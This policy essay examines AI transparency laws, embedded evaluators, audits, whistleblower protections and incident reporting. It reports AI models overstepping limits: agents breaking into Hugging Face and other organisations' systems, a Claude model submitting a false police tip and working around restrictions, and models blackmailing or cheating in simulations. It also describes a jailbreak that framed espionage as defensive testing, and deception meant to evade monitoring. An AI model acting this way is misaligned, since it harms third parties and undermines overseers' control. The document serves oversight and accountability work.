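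The best answer to this objection is that legislatures can make the requirements stricter later. Illinois took California's model and added audits within a year. But SB 53 does not become stricter automatically, so a later legislature would have to amend it or pass a new law.

Another worry is that companies will produce paperwork instead of improving safety. Brookings asked whether transparency reports would "drift toward boilerplate", and the Future of Privacy Forum reported that critics feared the rules would burden developers and inhibit innovation. SB 53 lets a company use a system card it would have written anyway, so the law probably adds little burden for a company with $500 million in revenue, but it may also add little to what the public already knows.

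SB 53, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, prescribes activities rather than results. It is stronger than that programme was because a company that publishes a procedure and ignores it risks a fine and a lawsuit. The ban on misleading statements is less effective against boilerplate, since a sentence such as "we take appropriate measures" is rarely false.

Thresholds based on computing power may also cover the wrong models. Critics of SB 1047 argued that a fixed threshold would capture routine models as computing became cheaper and miss smaller models that gained dangerous abilities through efficient training, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of state bills. Japan's Study Group had the same doubt. Brookings added that companies might deliberately stay just below the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's safety rules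 but not California's, regardless of its hacking ability.

Defenders of thresholds based on computing power usually argue that the alternatives are worse for a law that has to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A developer can estimate its computing power before training starts, and outsiders can sometimes check the estimate. A threshold based on ability would require tests, which the developer would probably run. The Californian experts considered computing power useful but wanted to combine it with other measures. SB 53 combines it with revenue, which spares small companies but does not measure how dangerous their models are. A new company with a very capable model and few sales would not have to publish a framework.

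California's procedure for updating the threshold is slow. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but this leaves developers less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

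### Whether the state laws will survive

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it, but courts give states some room to require factual disclosures from businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the rule was reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter about disclosure rules outside this category.

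A California law made social media companies report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In 2024, a federal appeals court found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to reveal their opinions on controversial subjects.

An AI developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by requiring it to explain which abilities it considers catastrophic and which safeguards it considers adequate. Experts disagree sharply about both. California could answer that the law requires companies to describe how they test a product they sell, which is closer to a safety data sheet than to an opinion about hate speech, and that it accepts any honest answer. On this reasoning, the duties to publish test results and basic facts about a model look fairly safe from legal challenge, but the duty to describe thresholds is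 more vulnerable. Leaving the substance to firms may help the law's defense because the state does not dictate a message, but it may also hurt that defense because firms must state a judgment.

The federal government has made this argument part of its campaign against state AI laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that have such laws.

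An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the larger threat comes from Congress, which can override state laws by passing a federal one (pre-emption). In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The consultancy KPMG (2026) warned in August that the state laws might still face challenges, but said they could become a national standard in practice if Congress did nothing. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed this route to a national standard under the name "reverse federalism".

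As of early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. Members of both parties had circulated a draft Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and the next Congress begins on 3 January. If it passed as drafted, it could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with California's new proposals. The federal framework would then largely determine what developers had to publish.

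## How outsiders check what firms say

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, the company gave a best estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have passed that point. Outsiders know about the difference because Anthropic showed the private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

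The public version left readers more confident than the company was, though it was not exactly false. California's ban on misleading statements is little help in such a case, because outsiders would not know there was a problem. People who can see inside a firm can help: assessors the firm invites in, auditors who check it against a standard, and employees who report what they see.

### Assessors inside the firm

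Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do damage while only the developer is using it, as OpenAI's experimental agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every place a model runs, and testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in those procedures.

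In September 2026, after that attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement first, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

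Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Syzov (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood"). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

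OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes work by four organisations. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR is examining misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role closely resembled contract work. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can request redactions and publication delays.

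| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks |
| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What they may publish | Their own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
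| What the firm can block | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

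Some of the limits matter more than others. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Transluce has no similar option under the rule on internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model was prone to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

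### What the assessors have reported

METR has published the most, and it has corrected Anthropic's reasoning more often than its conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had since appeared, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

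The disagreement over the August document was more important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, according to Brinsa, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

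METR also made its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. This estimate is of how fast the models improved, while Anthropic's "factor of 2" was about how much AI speeds up its research.

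Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. The work had begun in August, so older terms may have applied. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which evidence they have to trust METR about.

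A firm's right to cut material from an outside review can be a poor predictor of how much it will cut. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments. But the review relied only on Anthropic's internal document, and an assessor with better access will learn more that a firm wants to keep secret.

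Assessors have also found problems that the firms had apparently missed. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported the same kind of result at OpenAI. Finding such flaws may be the most useful thing assessors do, since the firm can fix them even if the public never sees the details. It is too early to judge OpenAI's new programme because Transluce was not due to start until early December.

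### Audits and certificates

A cram school that buys a tutoring chatbot will not read METR's reports, and the company selling the chatbot may not have the staff to follow them. An audit is easier to use because the auditor checks a firm against a fixed standard and says whether it passed. The firm can then show customers a certificate.

Japan's Study Group wanted the government to promote safety evaluation and certification, including by third parties, as one way to make AI safer without licensing it. Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An auditor checks whether the company has policies for AI, has assigned responsibility for it and regularly assesses its risks. Like Responsible Care's codes, the standard covers procedures, not results, so the cram school can learn very little from a certificate about what the chatbot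 will say to a distressed pupil.

For the gravest risks, a better standard may not be possible yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considered talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. Firms do not make structured, standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

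Apollo responds in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by proposing that developers make specific claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. In Apollo's work at OpenAI, which follows this plan, one claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can test this against records of what the models did. The claim is narrower than "our models are safe" and much easier to disprove. This approach does not fully answer Cotra, because the records might miss attempted subversion. For now, auditors can probably do more with routine questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised or protected its model weights as described. Illinois's audit requirement could still accomplish a fair amount through such checks.

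### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. An auditor who reported bad results could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different auditing system. Under this system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and engineers remeasured a sample of the plants to catch false readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

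Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. It may also make the prospects for AI assessment look better than they are. Engineers could take an instrument reading at the same chimney, and the regulator could punish plants that failed. An AI assessor often has to make a judgment that a second assessor might reasonably dispute, and no regulator is ready to act on most of what the assessor finds.

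Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture nevertheless looks uncomfortably like the old Gujarat system. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it, although Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. METR took no payment for assessing Anthropic except free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking only computing power and equipment from OpenAI.

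Refusing fees does not remove every tie to AI firms. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its revenue in 2025 and donations from OpenAI employees another 6%. The donors attached no conditions, but an organisation will probably think at times about where a third of its income comes from. Publishing the figures lets readers take this into account. The bigger departure from the Gujarat reform is that AI firms still choose their assessors, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff who come in.

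### Employees who report problems

Employees can talk to officials without an invitation from their employer, and the employer cannot redact what they say, but it can punish them. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

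SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter.

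An engineer who maintains servers and notices that agents have escaped does not hold one of the jobs SB 53 protects. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also does not protect contractors or, presumably, METR's staff, who must rely on their agreement with Anthropic.

The European Union protects more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. They must report a breach of the Act, but that includes much more than catastrophes. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted, anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to a developer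 of general-purpose models.

US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry, whatever their job, when they report breaches of federal law, failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public, or security lapses that might let someone steal the technology. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

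Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of conduct that certain statutes punish with criminal penalties or fines. The AI Promotion Act has neither, so an employee who told officials that the tutoring company was ignoring the AI guidelines would not be protected. This gap matters more when a government depends on firms' own accounts, because it needs employees who will contradict false ones.

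Whistleblowers are a limited check, even with good laws. Most see only part of what is going on, and some will be wrong. Winning a lawsuit years later may not save a whistleblower's career. Whistleblowers are better at telling officials where to look than at giving a balanced account of a model's risks.

### Secrecy, cost and scarce experts

Developers have good reason to worry about letting outsiders in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it now works inside two competing companies and would be an obvious target for anyone seeking both companies' secrets. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping the work on their own premises and devices, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and they already trust outside lawyers and accountants with secrets. Redaction has a greater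 drawback because it also weakens the public evidence. Sending the full text to somebody outside the management, as Transluce will do with OpenAI's safety committee, partly makes up for this.

Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Firms like the tutoring company could not host a team of assessors, so their realistic options are a certificate and whatever the model's developer passes on.

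Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and many of the people with that knowledge work for the developers. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would ease the shortage because less experienced assessors could run them. Recruiting from the developers would also help, but the recruits would be judging their former colleagues. OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which further reduce the number of available evaluators.

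Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners should worry its supporters a little. When David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision after the 2008 crisis, he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they examined. METR has so far been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, which is the best evidence against capture that an outsider could hope for. But unlike a bank with its examiners, Anthropic has no legal duty to keep METR in the building if their next disagreement is more expensive.

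## How AI incidents are reported to governments

In August 2026, while gathering transcripts of its models' work for METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. One transcript showed that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, an incident Anthropic had not noticed for about seven months.

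California and the EU require developers to report the most serious incidents to officials, and New York will do so from January 2027. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days. But a firm can report only the incidents it notices, and it is the first to decide whether an event qualifies as one.

### How firms notice incidents

Finding incidents can be hard even for a firm with complete records. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts quickly, but the agent overlooked some.

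After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Nobody thought the tests could have real victims, so nobody was watching for them.

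The wider search is reassuring, but it could miss incidents. One confined to Anthropic's own network might show no sign of internet access, and a model reviewing transcripts from its own family may overlook the same problems those models do. Other firms have less to search. A developer that lets anyone download its model has no transcripts of its use on other people's computers, and one that sells to the tutoring company may never hear that the chatbot leaked a pupil's address.

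Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report problems. California lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Which incidents count, and how soon firms must report them

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists four kinds. In the first, someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result. In the second, the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly throughout. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer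 to get round its controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable kind, to report such incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

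| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Nearly the same as California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
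| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Faster deadlines | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |

Developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, have no fixed deadline for reporting incidents. California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to the large ones. The state encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

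A short deadline helps officials warn people who are still in danger, but the report will include more guesswork. The EU code therefore asks for an early report followed by updates. California's 24-hour rule is for emergencies, and the developer sends that report to the appropriate authority, which could be the police.

The differences between reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. If a law had covered that incident, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 12 days compared with California's. Legislators who want faster reports might achieve more by requiring firms to search their records regularly.

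### Near misses, slow harm and misuse by customers

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and begins to break into a hospital's computers, and an engineer stops it just before it reaches the equipment that controls patients' drugs. Nobody is hurt. Under SB 53, the developer has to report this only if the agent deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents without expanding what counts as one. The law didn't require a report of the attack on Hugging Face for the same reason.

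The EU code would probably require a report on the hospital case as a serious cybersecurity breach. If the engineer had stopped the agent before it broke into anything, the code would require no separate report. It mentions near misses only as supporting data that developers should include when reporting a related serious incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 went further, covering events such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments narrowed the definition. Under a broad definition, firms could swamp a small office with reports of minor failures, but officials could also learn from near misses before anyone dies. Japan will face the same choice if it adopts the reporting duty it has proposed.

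The term "loss of control" is also open to dispute. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object to the claim that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue" when they reached Hugging Face's systems. In their view, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and the people in charge had not reliably enforced any boundaries. This is a useful reminder that those people were responsible. But a developer could use the same argument to claim that it never lost control of a model that was following instructions, even if someone had been hurt.

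Slow harm is harder still to report. If the tutoring chatbot gave anxious teenagers slightly bad advice about dieting, 60 of them might become seriously ill over a year without any single conversation looking alarming. These illnesses would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires the harm to arise from a single incident. Each illness might meet the EU's definition, which covers serious harm to one person, even if it is indirect. But the developer has to report only once it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. A doctor treating one of these teenagers would have no reason to suspect a chatbot, and the developer would see neither the doctor's notes nor the other 59 cases. The pattern would appear only after someone collected weak suspicions from many places.

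In September 2025, Anthropic detected that one of its customers, a state-sponsored group, was using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got the model to treat the operation as defensive security testing and left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic made the campaign public that November.

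Even if SB 53 had been in effect, it would probably not have required a report. The spies accessed the model as customers rather than by stealing its weights. The model did what they asked, so Anthropic had not lost control of it in the law's sense. Nothing suggests that the intrusions killed anyone or reached the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage. But the EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks, so a developer in the same position would find it much harder to justify not reporting the incident to the EU.

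### The report and what officials do with it

California's form for reporting incidents is brief. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to say when it discovered the incident, so officials cannot tell from the form whether it met the 15-day deadline. It also does not have to explain the cause or what it will do to prevent a repeat.

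Under the EU code, a developer reports more than it must in California. It analyses the root cause and describes the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model involved, its response, and its recommendations for the authorities. After the first report, it sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. In California, a developer may amend its report when it learns more but has no duty to send updates.

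Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. The office and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The office normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. It can pass on a warning quickly, but judging whether a model deceived its developer takes different skills, and SB 53 does not specify how to rank reports by urgency.

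The public sees very little of these incident reports. In California, they are exempt from the public records law. From January 2027, the state office that receives them must give the legislature and the governor an annual report that anonymizes and combines the incidents. The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have released even a count of the reports.

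California also lets developers follow a federal rule or guidance document instead of SB 53's reporting standards, if it is at least as strict and the office designates it. That would save firms from sending several versions of the same report during an emergency.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The public has learned about most incidents from the firms themselves, outside these legal channels. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one of the cases, although it had none.

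Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about it. They searched their records and found that the website that received it had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and others, some on websites run by federal, state and local agencies. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the cases much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, began changing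 its training and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026). In the statement Fortune quotes, they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The White House responded to the wider report by directing AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

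No reporting law required Anthropic to disclose the tip. Nobody was injured, and the model had not deceived Anthropic to evade its controls. A fake tip is a minor event if a spam filter catches it, but one that reached a detective could have wasted days of work or thrown suspicion on an innocent person. The police were right to want to know sooner, though a reporting deadline could only have shortened the part of the 81 days after Anthropic discovered the tip.

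Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police identified themselves, so their case, the only one with a named victim, received most of the headlines, and Anthropic was criticised for an incident that might otherwise have stayed in a spam folder. Another firm's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look for such incidents.

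### Why raw counts mislead

If candid firms attract more criticism, ranking firms by number of reports will make the problem worse. Suppose one developer has 200 incidents in a year and reports 5% of them, while a second has 50 and reports 40%. The first files 10 reports and the second files 20, so the second looks twice as bad even though it had a quarter as many incidents.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If the first developer improves its monitoring the next year, cuts its incidents to 150 and reports 10% of them, it files 15 reports. An official looking only at the reports would see a 50% increase, even though incidents had fallen by a quarter. Incident counts, like those for leaks or emissions, are also hard to compare without figures on usage.

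Officials need some idea of how many AI incidents go unreported. Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, since many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects of drugs. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with estimates of how many reactions had occurred. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

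Even serious reactions often went unreported. In the general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median was still 95% for serious reactions.

Officials cannot estimate the true number of reactions by multiplying reports by a fixed factor, because under-reporting rates vary too much. The middle half of the studies found rates between 82% and 98%. Ten reports would correspond to about 56 reactions at 82% and 500 at 98%.

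AI developers might report incidents more reliably than doctors report side effects, because there are few developers, they employ people to look for incidents, and large ones can face fines for not reporting. But developers also have stronger reasons to stay silent. A doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting a problem with a product someone else made, while a developer is reporting a problem with its own. Nobody has measured the reporting rate for AI incidents. The medical figures suggest it could be low, but they can't be used to estimate it.

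### Aviation's bargain with pilots

American aviation found a way to persuade people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

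The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA staff read each report and may call the pilot for details. They remove anything that could identify people before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. The system has received more than two million reports.

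Pilots get limited immunity in return for reporting. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA also cannot use the report as evidence unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

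SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public but, unlike aviation's reporting system, offers no immunity to those who report, so the attorney general could use a developer's account of its own mistake to help sue it. Rules modeled on aviation's might protect firms that promptly report near misses, while leaving them fully liable for actual harm and intentional acts. The reports would need to go to a body without enforcement powers.

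The bargain would not transfer perfectly to AI companies. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can hide who filed a report. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone who followed the news could guess which one had lost control of hundreds of agents. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on board. A company might use immunity to avoid penalties, reporting the same kind of failure every month and never fixing it. Regulators could respond by withdrawing the protection from repeat offenders, as the five-year rule does for pilots.

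NASA warns that even in this system, the number of reports does not show how often an event occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are useful because they explain how things go wrong.

### Databases built from news reports

Because official reports are secret, researchers mostly rely on public databases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, lets anyone submit a case, usually with a news article as evidence. Editors decide whether to accept each case, and they group articles about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to sort and summarise them.

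Automation lets the OECD cover far more news than volunteers could read, but the entries need careful interpretation. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry from April, describes Anthropic's finding that emotion-like internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could lead it to blackmail or cheat in high-pressure simulations. According to the AI-generated summary, no real-world harm occurred. The entry belongs in the monitor, which records hazards as well as incidents, but counting entries by company would penalise Anthropic for publishing a safety study.

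Both databases depend on news coverage, which favors famous companies, English-speaking countries and strange or frightening stories. A chatbot that submits a murder tip makes headlines in Singapore and India, while one that gives hundreds of pupils slightly bad advice may never appear in the news. Most of what happens inside developers doesn't enter the databases until the developers announce it.

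The timing of announcements can also create a false trend. In the months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and in September OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. A chart based on the dates of news articles would show a sudden rise in incidents in the second half of 2026. It would place Anthropic's fourth incident in September, although it happened in January. Some of the rise may be real, since agents were becoming more capable, but firms were also searching old records.

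Press databases could still help officials estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose a regulator has received reports of 20 incidents and journalists have found 10, with two incidents on both lists. The regulator has then received reports of one fifth of the incidents that journalists found. If the two lists are independent, the regulator's 20 incidents are probably about a fifth of all incidents, so the total would be about 100.

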